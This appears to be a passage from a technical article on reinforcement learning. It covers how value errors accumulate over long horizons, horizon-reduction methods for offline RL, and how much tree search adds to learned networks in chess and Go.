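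A player acting greedily on V already gets the Newton step without building a search tree, because the step comes from comparing moves one step ahead. Only a player that takes its move straight from a policy network skips it. Searching deeper helps by improving the starting point for the Newton step, so it should matter less as the learned values get better. *On-line Policy Iteration with Policy Switching for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) observes that there seems to be no general rule for choosing a starting point for Newton's method, so it is hard to say in advance how good the learned values have to be.

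### Why finer time steps shrink the gap

Many tasks are long because the agent acts very often, which shrinks the difference in value between actions. Suppose pushing a cart the wrong way lowers the total reward by 0.5 for each second the push lasts, counting all later consequences. If the agent chooses ten times a second, one wrong push loses 0.05, so the agent still picks the right push when each value estimate is off by less than 0.025. At a hundred choices a second, the loss is 0.005 and the limit is 0.0025. A network whose estimates are off by 0.01 therefore ranks the pushes reliably at ten choices a second but may get them wrong at a hundred.

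Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved the general version, crediting Leemon Baird with the informal argument in 1994. If δt is the length of a time step and the value function is smooth, then

Q(s,a) = V(s) + a term proportional to δt

In the limit of continuous time, Q equals V for every action and contains no information about which action is better.

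Each wrong push loses little, but an agent that keeps misranking the pushes still loses 0.5 every second. The worst-case bound also rises, from 1.98 to about 19.9 with e still at 0.01, because keeping the same horizon in seconds with ten times as many steps means raising γ from 0.99 to about 0.999.

Tallec and colleagues tested the effect on simulated control tasks, averaging five runs per setting. They used DDPG, a standard deep Q-learning method for continuous actions. As the time steps got shorter, its performance fell on two walking tasks and became more erratic on a pendulum. Their alternative learns V separately from a rescaled advantage, (Q − V)/δt, whose size doesn't shrink with the time step. It held up well on the pendulum and two walking tasks but was not clearly stable on a third, Half-Cheetah. They suspect that this task's value function has jumps, which would violate the smoothness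 assumption. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) instead alters the Bellman backup to widen the gap without changing which action is optimal, and reports significantly better performance.

An agent can also avoid the problem by choosing less often. If the cart's controller runs at a hundred steps a second but holds each push for ten steps, a wrong choice again loses 0.05 and the tolerance returns to 0.025. The agent also has fewer chances to repeat a mistake. If each action lasts k steps and the rewards along the way are known, the loss per decision is at most 2γᵏe. Decisions occur only every k steps, so the total loss is at most 2γᵏe/(1 − γᵏ). With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, this bound is 0.19 for k = 10, compared with 1.98 for k = 1. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) gives an expression of the same form for lookahead over several steps, with added terms for model and planner error.

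This smaller bound measures the loss against the best behaviour that the ten-step actions allow. An agent that can't change its push for a tenth of a second may miss something that a faster agent would catch, and better value estimates won't fix that.

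## How errors build up in bootstrapped values over long horizons

The bounds on greedy action assume a given level of error in the value estimates. A long task can also increase that error, because bootstrapping trains each estimate on the next one, including its error.

### A thousand small errors

Suppose a network learns values by one-step backups, without discounting, for a task that lasts 1,000 steps. The network never fits its targets exactly, so assume every estimate ends up 0.001 above its target. The estimate for the last state is then 0.001 too high. The target for the state before it includes that error, so that state's estimate is 0.002 too high. The error grows by 0.001 with each step back, and the estimate for the first state is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0 too high. If the task pays a single reward of 1 at the end, the error at the start is as large as the reward.

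*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that, along a fixed chain of steps, the value error at any state exactly equals the sum of the one-step errors from there to the end. Training measures only the one-step errors, so an engineer watching the loss in this example would see errors of 0.001 and no sign that the first value is off by 1.0.

If the one-step errors have random signs, they partly cancel, and the typical total error grows with the square root of the horizon, to about 0.03 here. If they share a sign, the total grows in proportion to the horizon. Xu and colleagues give the example of a network that pulls all its values towards zero in a task where every reward is negative, so it overestimates a little at every step.

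If each bootstrapping step adds an error of up to 0.001, discounting with γ = 0.99 limits the accumulated error to 0.1. But it also shrinks a reward of 1 that is 1,000 steps away to about 0.00004, so the error can still be more than 2,000 times larger than that reward's contribution to the value estimate.

Longer backups shorten the chain. With 50-step returns the chain has 20 links instead of 1,000, so a bias of 0.001 per link adds up to only 0.02. But each backup now follows 49 further actions chosen by whatever policy collected the data. If each of those actions loses 0.0005 in value compared with the best one, the 980 actions along the chain add an error of 0.49. The total error of 0.51 is still about half of the 1.0 that one-step backups give.

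With random errors the comparison reverses. Xu and colleagues estimate the squared error at the start as

(H/n) × L + (1 − 1/n)² × H² × A²

where H is the horizon, n the length of each backup, L the average squared training error, and A the average value lost by a logged action. With one-step errors of typical size 0.001, one-step backups leave an error of about 0.03, while 50-step backups over the same imperfect data leave 0.49. The data collector's mistakes all push the estimate down, so they never cancel. Long backups therefore pay off when the network's own errors share a sign, or when the data are very good.

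### Why the errors tend to share a sign

Q-learning's target uses the highest estimate at the next state, and taking a maximum turns random errors into overestimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and their estimates are independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability. The higher of the two is 0.1 too high in three cases out of four, so on average the maximum is 0.05 too high. With ten such actions, it is 0.1 too high almost every time. The backup passes this excess to the previous state's estimates, and taking the maximum of those can add more.

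A common remedy for overestimation is to train two networks and use the lower of their estimates as the target. Another is to let one network choose the action and a second one score it, so that an overestimate by the first inflates the target only if the second also overestimates that action. Overestimates would be harmless if they were equal across actions, but networks' errors usually differ from one action to another.

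An agent that acts while it learns can correct an overestimate by trying the action, getting less than it expected, and lowering the estimate. *Offline reinforcement learning* learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, so the agent can't test its estimates this way. *GTRL* (2026) explains that the maximum over estimated values can fall on an action missing from the recordings, and then no data can lower that action's estimate. Implicit Q-learning, a widely used offline method, avoids the problem by estimating a near-best value from the recorded actions alone.

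### When the estimates run away

Accumulated errors still settle at some level, except that they may never do so under a combination researchers call the *deadly triad*. It consists of bootstrapping, function approximation (a network or formula whose parameters many states share), and off-policy data, in which states and actions appear in different proportions than the learned policy would produce.

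Bootstrapped errors can grow even in a task with only two states. Suppose a formula with one parameter, w, estimates the value of the first state as w and the second as 2w. The first state leads to the second, the second ends the task, and neither step gives a reward, so both true values are 0. The data contain only the first step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the target for the first state is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. This is higher than the current estimate, so the update raises w, which also raises the target. With a step size of 0.1, w grows by 8% per update, and from a starting value of 1 it reaches about 2,200 after 100 updates.

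Taking away any one ingredient stops the growth:

- If a table stores the two states separately, the second value stays put and the first settles at 0.9 times it.
- If the learner waits for the final outcome, its target is 0 and w shrinks by 10% per update.
- If the data include the second step as often as the first, the update from that step cuts w by 40%, which outweighs the 8% growth.

Offline value learning with a neural network usually combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, and together these can make errors in the value estimates feed back into the training targets and grow. Deep Q-learning slows this feedback by computing its targets from an older copy of the network, which helps in practice but doesn't remove the cause.

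### The combination lock

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, built a small task to isolate the build-up of errors. It has H states in a row and two actions. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The forward action is chosen at random for each state, so the agent has to learn each one separately. The agent gets a reward of -1 for every step until it reaches the end.

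One experiment compared a deep Q-network trained with one-step backups to another trained with 64-step backups, on combination locks from 256 to 4,096 states long. The one-step network's success rate fell faster as the lock grew. Its training errors were about the same as the 64-step network's, but its values were much further from the true ones, and the gap widened with distance from the goal. A larger network, a lower learning rate and slower updates to the target network gave little or no improvement.

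The lock is hard for one-step learning because the learner's errors are largest far from the goal, where the action gap is smallest. At the first state of a 4,096-step lock, the right action is worth −4,096 and the wrong one, which wastes a single step, is worth −4,097, so the half-gap condition allows an error of less than 0.5 on values in the thousands. Near the goal, the gap is thousands of steps wide because a mistake there loses all the progress.

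The data also suited long backups. Each 64-step recording contained either 64 right actions or 64 wrong ones, so a right action never came before a mistake. Xu and colleagues later repeated the test with some faulty recordings. On clean data, the one-step network's value error grew about a thousandfold as the number of states rose from 512 to 4,096, and 64-step backups avoided this. When they replaced between 0.2% and 2.2% of the later actions with wrong ones, the 64-step network's estimates became badly wrong. The faults didn't affect the one-step network, but its error still grew with length.

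### Four robot tasks and a billion steps of data

Park and colleagues then asked whether more data would solve long tasks. They used four simulated robotics tasks: moving eight cubes into place, using a robot arm to solve the button puzzle Lights Out with 20 buttons and with 24, and walking a humanoid through a giant maze. They generated up to a billion steps of data for each task, about a thousand times the usual amount. They also removed other difficulties, for example by giving the learner exact positions instead of camera images.

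None of the four standard methods that Park and colleagues tried solved all four tasks, and all four methods scored zero on the cubes at every data size. The same methods generally did well with two cubes or 16 buttons, on recordings from the same kind of scripted robot, which suggests the data were good enough. The team also tried nine fixes to the strongest method, including networks of up to 591 million parameters, Transformers, ten value networks instead of two, and training for five times as long. Some fixes helped on the maze, and larger networks helped somewhat on other tasks, but none helped as much overall as shortening the horizon.

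Long tasks have two horizons that can be shortened. The *value horizon* is the number of backups between a state and the goal, and n-step returns of 25 or 50 steps reduce it. The *policy horizon* matters because the policy network has to map each state and distant goal to the right movement, which can be very complicated even when the values are perfect. Splitting the policy into two networks shortens this horizon, with one proposing a subgoal 25 or 50 steps away and the other choosing the movements that reach it.

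The table gives success rates in percent at the end of training, with a billion recorded steps for the first three tasks and 100 million for the maze. The imitation methods copy the recorded behaviour without learning values.

| Task | One-step values | n-step values | Plain imitation | Two-level imitation | SHARSA | Double SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 21 | 16 |
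| Puzzle, 20 buttons | 16 | 71 | 0 | 5 | 96 | 98 |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons | 16 | 36 | 0 | 4 | 71 | 72 |
| Humanoid maze | 36 | 91 | 6 | 27 | 53 | 68 |

Shortening the value horizon raised success sharply on the puzzles and the maze, with the network and everything else unchanged. It did not help on the cubes, where only splitting the policy raised success above zero. SHARSA, the method Park and colleagues propose, shortens the value horizon and splits the policy into two networks. It samples 32 subgoals from the upper network, which is trained to imitate the data, and chooses the best one using a value network trained with n-step backups. The lower network, trained to imitate the recorded movements, then produces movements towards that subgoal. Double SHARSA also uses values to choose among 32 sampled movements.

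SHARSA has no world model and doesn't compare sequences of future actions. It acts greedily on learned values, choosing among subgoals instead of single movements. On these tasks, then, changing how the values and the policy were trained solved much of the long-horizon problem without search at decision time.

SHARSA only partly solves the problem, though. On the cubes, it reached the easiest of five test goals 99% of the time and almost never reached the others. Its average success rate on the cubes fell from 36% with 100 million steps of data to 21% with a billion. Park and colleagues say that two levels only reduce the build-up of errors, and that their method assumes the recordings are near-optimal over short stretches. They can't rule out that one-step learning would succeed with a much larger network and a very low learning rate. They also cite theoretical results suggesting that a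 long horizon need not make reinforcement learning harder, though no one had yet turned those results into a practical deep-learning method.

### Choosing which backups to lengthen

Xu and colleagues address the weakness they found with their corrupted locks. Their method extends a backup through a recorded action only if the value network assigns that action a value at least as high as the best of several alternatives sampled from a model that imitates the data. Otherwise, the backup stops there and uses the network's estimate. On corrupted locks of every length, the method had lower value error than both one-step and 64-step learning.

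On six simulated robotics tasks with horizons of 500 to 4,000 steps, the method reached an average success rate of 74%, compared with 49% for 8-step backups, the best of the simpler methods. An otherwise identical version that always extended its backups had the lowest average. These scores come after a million training steps on recorded data and another million in which the agent could also act. After the recorded data alone, the method averaged 40%, and on one maze its success rate rose from 1% to 87% once the agent could act. That fits the earlier point about overestimation, since acting lets an agent discover which actions it overrates.

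On eight longer manipulation tasks, lasting up to 5,000 steps, the robot committed to 25 movements at a time. The selective method averaged 82%, compared with 53% for 100-step backups and 46% for 200-step ones, though Xu and colleagues ran each setting only once. The 200-step backups did worse than the 100-step ones on seven of the eight tasks, as their formula predicts when the recorded actions are imperfect.

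The backups were surprisingly short. In the first set of tasks, 77% covered one step, 17% covered two, and none covered more than six of the sixteen available. The average was therefore fewer than 1.5 steps, which hardly shortens a chain of thousands. Xu and colleagues conclude that the method works by choosing the right backups to extend, which complicates the simple account in which the number of links determines the error. The method also relies on the value network to judge the recorded actions, so if the network ranks them badly, the method will extend the wrong backups.

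### What a short window can lose

In *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nidadala and Guthi (2026) argue that shortening the horizon can lose information that no amount of data can recover. They support this with three small constructed tasks and report no experiments.

In one task, the agent chooses left or right, walks down a long corridor, and receives a reward of 1 at the end if it chose left and 0 if it chose right. If a learner trains only on recordings that begin after the choice and stop before the reward, its data are the same for both choices. A second task has two separate corridors, but the learner represents them identically, so it still can't distinguish them. In a third task, each greedy action gives an immediate reward of 1, but taking even one causes a large penalty at the end. With a window of 10, a learner that adds up only the rewards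 in view calculates a total of 11 for always acting greedily. If the penalty is 100, the true total is −89, whereas never acting greedily gives 0.

The proofs hold for the learners they describe, but those learners are more limited than the methods in the experiments above. An n-step backup accounts for what happens after its window by adding the estimated value of the state where the window ends. In the penalty task, that value carries the −100 back to the start, provided the state records whether the agent has ever been greedy. Even a one-step backup can learn about the whole future if the states are complete. Information about the future is lost when the learner discards the later part of the task or when the state leaves out something important.

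The second problem is common in practice, since a robot with a camera and a short memory often has no record of what it did a minute ago. Search has no advantage here, because a world model learned from the same cut recordings couldn't predict the reward at the end of the corridor either.

### Joining halves instead of adding steps

In some tasks, the only aim is to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. If a goal is d steps away, its value can be set to γᵈ. Values then multiply along a route, so a stretch of 3 steps followed by one of 4 gives γ³ × γ⁴ = γ⁷. The value of a long route is therefore the product of the values of its two halves, if the midpoint lies on a shortest path. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025) turned this into a learning rule in *Transitive RL*. The learner can build values for 2 steps from values for 1, then 4 from 2, and at best reach 1,024 steps in ten rounds instead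 of about a thousand. They report better results than earlier offline methods on very long goal-reaching tasks.

Each join adds together the errors of both halves, so replacing about a thousand one-step backups with ten rounds of joins doesn't necessarily cut the error to a hundredth. Suppose the learner estimates distances, and each fit adds an error of 0.001 steps however long the route. A route of 1,024 steps takes 1,023 joins, so its estimate is off by about 1 step, the same as with one-step backups. If each fit is instead off by 0.1% of the distance it estimates, ten rounds leave an error of about 10 steps, while one-step backups accumulate an error of more than 500. How much the method can gain depends on which of these assumptions better describes the errors networks make.

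The rule also has to pick a good midpoint, and picking the one with the best estimate means taking another maximum over uncertain estimates. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) avoids some of this by splitting recorded routes into a tree and learning the short pieces before the long ones that depend on them. On its own, this recovers only the values of the behaviour in the recordings, so the method needs a second training objective to join parts of different recordings into better routes. Xu and colleagues point out that methods that use the structure of goal-reaching don't apply to tasks with other kinds of reward.

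### Errors in a learned world model

Errors also build up in search when the agent has to learn its world model, because the model predicts each step from its own prediction of the previous one. If each prediction adds an error of 0.001 and the environment passes errors on unchanged, the error after 1,000 steps is 1.0, the same as in the value chain. If the environment instead magnifies every difference by 1% per step, the error is about 2,100. A Bellman backup never magnifies the error it inherits unless shared parameters feed it back, as in the two-state example. A planner also takes a maximum over plans, which favours plans that look better than they are because of model errors.

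A model has an advantage over a bootstrapped value in training because its target is the next state the agent actually observed, so learning the second step doesn't depend on having learned the first. Park and colleagues note in their study of the horizon that the biases that build up in bootstrapped values don't build up in ordinary prediction tasks. A model's errors compound only when the agent uses it, and only as far as the agent looks ahead, while the errors in a bootstrapped value compound during training, over the whole distance to the reward.

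None of the experiments above compares the two kinds of error directly. In their study, Park and colleagues left methods with world models for later work, and Xu and colleagues compared their method only with others that learn values without a model. The results show that better value learning improves performance on long robot tasks, but not whether a planner with a learned model would have done better still. In chess and Go the rules provide an exact model, so a deeper search adds no model error, and its gains over a greedy player come from correcting the learned values.

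## Chess without search

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues named chess as one of three games that are exceptions to the usual practice of doing most of the work during training. Several groups have since tested that exception with *searchless play*, in which a program chooses its move using one network pass, or one pass per legal move, without building a tree of future moves.

### A network that learns from a searcher

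In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested how much of a search-based chess engine's strength a network can learn. They generated the training data with Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine of the time, which searches far ahead and scores the positions it reaches with a small, fast network. They extracted about 530 million distinct positions from 10 million Lichess games and ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position. The dataset, ChessBench, contains 15.3 billion action values and took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish computation.

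Each action value is Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances after the move, as a percentage. An advantage worth one pawn counts as 59%, and one worth a queen as about 96%. The networks divide this scale into 128 equal bins and predict the probability that the value falls in each.

Ruoss and colleagues compared three things that a network could learn from Stockfish, each of which gives a different way to choose a move:

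- *Action values.* The network receives a position and one legal move, and predicts the winning chances after that move. The player runs the network once for every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate.
- *State values.* The network receives only a position. The player tries each legal move, evaluates the position it leads to, and picks the one that is worst for the opponent.
- *Stockfish's best move.* The network receives a position and predicts the move Stockfish would choose, so the player needs a single pass. Researchers call this behavioural cloning.

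Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and only the differences between ratings are meaningful. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% of the points in their games, and one rated 400 points above should score 91%.

In a comparison of small networks trained on a million games, the action-value player rated 235 points above the state-value player and 492 above the one trained to copy the best move. Much of that lead came from having more training data, since each position gives about 29 action values but only one state value and one best move. When each network was trained on 40 million examples, the action-value and state-value players were equally strong, and the copying player was about 250 points weaker than both. Ruoss and colleagues suspect it was weaker because its training labels don't include how good the other moves are.

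### Two ratings for one network

The largest network, a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) with 270 million parameters, learned action values. In 174 blitz games against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Memorization can't explain this, since almost every game soon reaches positions that weren't in the training data. But against other programs on the site, its rating was 2299.

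To compare the network with programs that search, the team ran a tournament with 400 games between each pair of players and fixed the rating scale so that the network again rated 2299. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design, rated 2858 with 400 simulations per move. Each simulation follows one line of play down the search tree and evaluates the position at its end. Stockfish rated 2935 with 1.5 seconds per move. With 50 milliseconds per legal move, the setting that produced the network's training labels, it rated 2711, which is 412 points above the network.

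The searchless network's 2895 and Leela's 2858 are ratings on different scales, so the higher number doesn't mean the network is stronger. In the tournament, Leela was 559 rating points ahead, a gap that corresponds to scoring about 96 points in 100 games.

Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap between the network's two Lichess ratings. People resign lost games, while programs play on and give the network chances to spoil a win. People and programs also rarely play each other on the site, so their ratings may have drifted apart. And programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (*Beyond Search-Imitation*, 2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks. They point out that the ratings come from online blitz and engine matches, that online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings, and that nobody has tested the networks at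 slow time controls.

The tournament also included AlphaZero and Leela with their search switched off, which shows what search adds to a given network.

| Network | Policy network, one pass | Value network, one pass per legal move | Tree search, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search added 478 points to AlphaZero's value player and 440 to Leela's. By Bertsekas's argument, search should matter less as the learned values improve. Leela did gain less, but only by 38 points, even though its value player was 426 points stronger than AlphaZero's. Leela's value player came close to AlphaZero with search, so better training can add nearly as much strength as 400 simulations. But a better network also gives search a better starting point, and Leela's lead over AlphaZero was nearly as large with search as without it.

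The two value players beat the policy players built on the same networks by 215 and 126 points. That fits the earlier point that a player comparing moves one step ahead already gets the Newton step. But such a player still evaluates every legal move, about 30 per position, so "searchless" here means a search one move deep. It can also be slow. Leela's value player took 117 milliseconds per move on a single chip, compared with 4 for the policy player, because it evaluated the legal moves one at a time. Leela's tree search took about as long as the value player.

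The DeepMind network resembles the plain deep Q-network that Hubinger and colleagues expected to need something like an internal tree search, but it learned from labels produced by a chess engine that searches, not from its own games. Its moves alone are not enough to determine whether it does such a search internally.

### A better network for less computation

The DeepMind network reads a chess position as a line of 77 characters. This puts two opposite corners of the board as far apart as any two squares can be, even though a bishop can cross between them in one move. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a unit and uses the current position to compute how much attention each square should give to every other. The largest model for playing strength has 191 million parameters. It learned from games Leela played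 against itself with search, predicting both the moves the search favoured and the result of the game.

Monroe and colleagues ran their own tournament, again fixing the DeepMind network's rating at 2299. Their network rated 2374 when it played directly from its policy and 2466 when it compared the values of all legal moves, each with a margin of error of about 37 points. They estimate that the policy player, which makes one pass through the network per move, uses about 1/56 of the DeepMind network's computation.

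The 2466 is close to AlphaZero's 2470 with 400 simulations, but the two ratings may not be comparable. Both scales put the DeepMind network at 2299, which fixes only one point on each, and the other ratings depend on who else is playing. Monroe and colleagues also tested an older convolutional Leela network, which was rated 2096 using its policy and 2168 using its values. The convolutional Leela network in the DeepMind tournament was rated about 200 and 250 points higher, respectively. Neither team establishes whether these are the same network, so the gap could come from the networks or from the scales.

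The Leela engine also gained more than 100 points at each of three time controls when it searched with the new network instead of the older one. Leela versions with such networks won three events of the Top Chess Engine Championship, a series of online computer tournaments, ahead of fields that included Stockfish. Without search, the same change of network added 278 points in policy play and 298 in value play. Search may therefore have made up for much of what the older network lacked, but the gain with search may also be smaller because strong engines draw many of their games.

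### Why a searcher is a poor model to copy

Leela's networks learn to predict which moves a tree search examines most. Miłosz and colleagues argue that this is a poor training target for a player that doesn't search, because the best move for a player that searches isn't always the best move for one that doesn't. For example, a sacrifice that wins only if ten exact moves follow is excellent for a player who will find all ten and bad for one who will probably miss one. The training positions are also a poor match, because they come from games between strong players that search, and a weaker player without search soon reaches positions that those players would have avoided.

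To correct both problems, Miłosz and colleagues trained the released Chessformer network by having it play against itself, with one pass per move and no search. They used an actor-critic method, which judges the network's moves by its own value estimates. A penalty kept the network from abandoning moves it had originally favored. Without the penalty, its play narrowed until a single opening line had 99.9% of the probability.

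After 2,000 training steps, the highest-rated version was 16.6 rating points above the original, with a margin of error of 8.3. In 1,000 games against the original, it won 361, drew 318 and lost 321. Miłosz and colleagues warn that picking the best of many versions inflates the figure. The mismatch between searching and searchless play may be real, but correcting it this way gained fewer than 20 points, while search adds several hundred.

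Their analysis of the mistakes helps explain why the gain was small. Across about 232,000 puzzle positions, the original network chose a wrong move in 6,840, and in 71% of those the right move was its second choice. The new training corrected 1,595 of the mistakes, but none of the 390 in which the original network had given the right move less than a 5% chance, because a network that learns from its own games learns little about moves it almost never plays. A tree search can follow the network's first and second choices for several moves and compare where they lead, without further training.

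Miłosz and colleagues also trained a copy of the network directly on puzzle solutions. Its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, a gain nearly three times the largest from self-play, but its rating fell by 258 points. It lost 730 of 1,000 games against the network it started from. They attribute the drop to the training positions, which were not the ones the network meets in its own games. Puzzle accuracy was also a poor guide to playing strength in the DeepMind results. The 270-million-parameter network solved 95.4% of the puzzles and AlphaZero with search solved 95.6%, but AlphaZero's rating was 171 points higher.

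Puzzles are more useful for measuring how far ahead a single pass can judge. The original Chessformer network solved this share of puzzles with a forced mate:

| Moves to mate | Solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

The network solves a puzzle only if every move it plays keeps the mate, so some of the decline comes from having more moves to get right. After the correct first move of a mate in five, a mate in four remains. If it is as hard as the other mates in four, the network finds the first move of a mate in five about 75% of the time (58.0 divided by 77.2). The same calculation gives 83% for mates in four and 94% for mates in three. So the network's judgement, unlike exact values, gets worse with distance from mate, even over a few moves.

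### What each extra search adds

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) tested one network over a wide range of search budgets. The network has 6.32 million parameters and learned chess from scratch by playing itself for 2.5 days on eight graphics cards. Braun rated it in 100-game matches against the older Stockfish 13, with a fixed amount of search per move.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the previous row |
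|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first 100 searches add about as much as the next 99,900 combined. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 searches still helps. Braun estimates that 100,000 searches take less than five seconds.

The exact numbers are less certain than the shape of the curve. Matches against two Stockfish settings gave ratings that differed by 128 points with 100 searches and by 4 points with 100,000. The larger budgets also ran several searches in parallel, which can make each one less useful. Braun took the rating scale from a published calibration of Stockfish 13, so the 3,251 rating does not mean that this small engine is stronger than the Stockfish 16 that rated 2,935 in the DeepMind tournament.

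The 1,658 also doesn't show how well a network can play without search. Engines that search need a fast network because they run it many times per move. Braun's has about a thirtieth of the parameters of the largest Chessformer model. A network built to play without search can use far more computation in a single pass.

Braun also trained a smaller network, with about 470,000 parameters, on the larger one's self-play data. With 100,000 searches it rated 2,873, slightly below the larger network with 1,000. At this level, making the network 13 times larger improved the rating about as much as searching 100 times more.

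In this case, search did not make up for a weak network. The larger network led by 417 points at 10,000 searches and still led by 378 at 100,000. In an earlier experiment with another small copy, the original network's lead grew from 176 points at 25 searches to 258 at 250. Braun attributes this to deeper search amplifying the advantage of a network that directs it better. This is hard to reconcile with the Leela result, where search seemed to narrow the gap between networks. The two projects used very different networks and opponents, and nobody has yet run the comparison that would explain the disagreement.

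### Where searchless play goes wrong

Some failures occur because the network lacks information. A chess game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times, but the DeepMind network receives only the current position, so it can repeat moves in a game it is winning. Tablebases that don't account for the fifty-move rule have a similar fault. Ruoss and colleagues added a check that sets a move's value to 50% if it would complete a third repetition. The check covers only one move ahead, so an opponent can still force a repetition later. Chessformer's input includes the seven previous positions, which provides some of the missing history.

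Winning positions cause a different problem. ChessBench records every forced mate as 100%, and with 128 bins, any advantage above about 13 pawns also falls into the top bin. The action gap between a mate in three and a mate in five is therefore zero in the training labels. The network chooses between such moves more or less at random, may follow a different plan on the next move, and sometimes fails to win. A greedy player using a tablebase that records only wins, draws and losses can fail to make progress for the same reason.

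The team addressed this by bringing back some search. If the network and Stockfish both rated the network's five best moves above 99%, the program played the one Stockfish ranked highest. Its Lichess results therefore include some help from Stockfish's search in won positions.

Tactical mistakes matter more. Strong human players who reviewed the network's games for the team found that a single blunder decided most of its losses to other programs. In one game it captured a pawn with its bishop, and the opponent then won the bishop with one pawn move. In another, the network strongly favoured giving up a rook for a knight, while Stockfish evaluated the exchange as bad. By its next move, the network's evaluation agreed with Stockfish's. Looking one full move further before the capture would probably have revealed this change in time, and a short search corrects this kind of error.

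Positions unlike the training data are harder still. Chess960 has nearly the same rules as ordinary chess, but the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. The smallest of the three main DeepMind networks, with 9 million parameters, had a rating of 2054 against programs on Lichess in ordinary chess and 1539 in Chess960.

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested how a chess network handles unfamiliar positions. They trained a 270-million-parameter network to copy Stockfish's best moves, after removing positions with unusual material, such as three white queens, from ChessBench. The network is much weaker than DeepMind's, with a Lichess rating of about 1550 in very fast games, perhaps partly because it learned by copying. It learned how the pieces move much more generally than it learned which moves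 are good. Nothing forced it to play legal moves, but it did so in every familiar test position and in more than 96% of the unfamiliar ones that could arise in chess or from a shuffled start. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90% of its moves were still legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice, compared with 56% on ordinary positions.

In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network finished third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. Its rating was 214 points above one of these versions in ordinary chess but 24 points below it in Chess960. Its Lichess rating was about the same in both games. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that shuffling the pieces hurts human opponents too, since people also rely on familiar patterns and memorized openings, while Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position.

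The network did worst in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. It finished last, though it won 76 of its 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde because its search aims for checkmate and White has no king, so Mészáros and colleagues used a version of the engine that supports the variant. Given Horde's rules and goal, that engine could search the game without having learned it from examples. The network had no input that could specify the new goal.

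## Go and other games without search

AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, shows how much search can add to a strong network. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). It uses one network, which outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. During training games, the program ran a tree search of 1,600 simulations before each move. Training then moved the network's probabilities towards the search's choices and its estimate towards the game's result, and the improved network guided the next searches. Training the final network took 29 million games.

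The team rated the finished program twice. It reached 5,185 with five seconds of search per move and 3,055 when it played the network's most probable move without search. Taken literally, the gap of 2,130 points means that the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. But the raw network was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which had used search on 176 graphics cards to beat the European champion in 2015. Better training had made a single pass through the network almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan with search.

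KataGo is a strong open-source program with a similar design. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the strongest KataGo network at the time had a rating of about 2,738 without search, the level of a weak professional. The best human player was rated 3,845. Searching with 8 simulations per move raised KataGo's rating to about 3,060, and 512 simulations raised it to about 4,500. These estimates assume that ratings carry over from one opponent to another, which the attacks in the same paper show is not always true. KataGo's website lists larger networks released since then, so the program is probably stronger without search today.

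Wang and colleagues also found that KataGo's rating rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the search budget, for weak and strong networks alike. For one older network, they extrapolated a gain of 834 points from 1,600 simulations to 80,000. In Braun's chess tests, going from 1,000 to 100,000 added 326 points. Part of the difference comes from draws, which are frequent in chess and compress its ratings compared with those in Go, as *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) notes.

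DeepMind's MuZero searches with a learned model instead of the game's rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict the reward, the value and the best move after each imagined action, and ran the tree search inside that model. In Go, searches of up to ten seconds worked as well with the learned model as with the exact rules, although training searches took only a tenth of a second. In a 2020 post, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported that MuZero gained more than 1,000 Elo points when given 50 seconds per move instead of 0.1, and compared this to the gap between a strong amateur and the strongest professional.

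AlphaZero, which searches with the exact rules, overtook MuZero at the longest thinking times. KataGo's author, who posts as lightvector, explained in *MuZero beats AlphaZero* that MuZero's representation of the board loses accuracy each time it passes through the learned model. Earlier sections described this build-up of model error, which mattered in Go only in very long searches.

### The ladder

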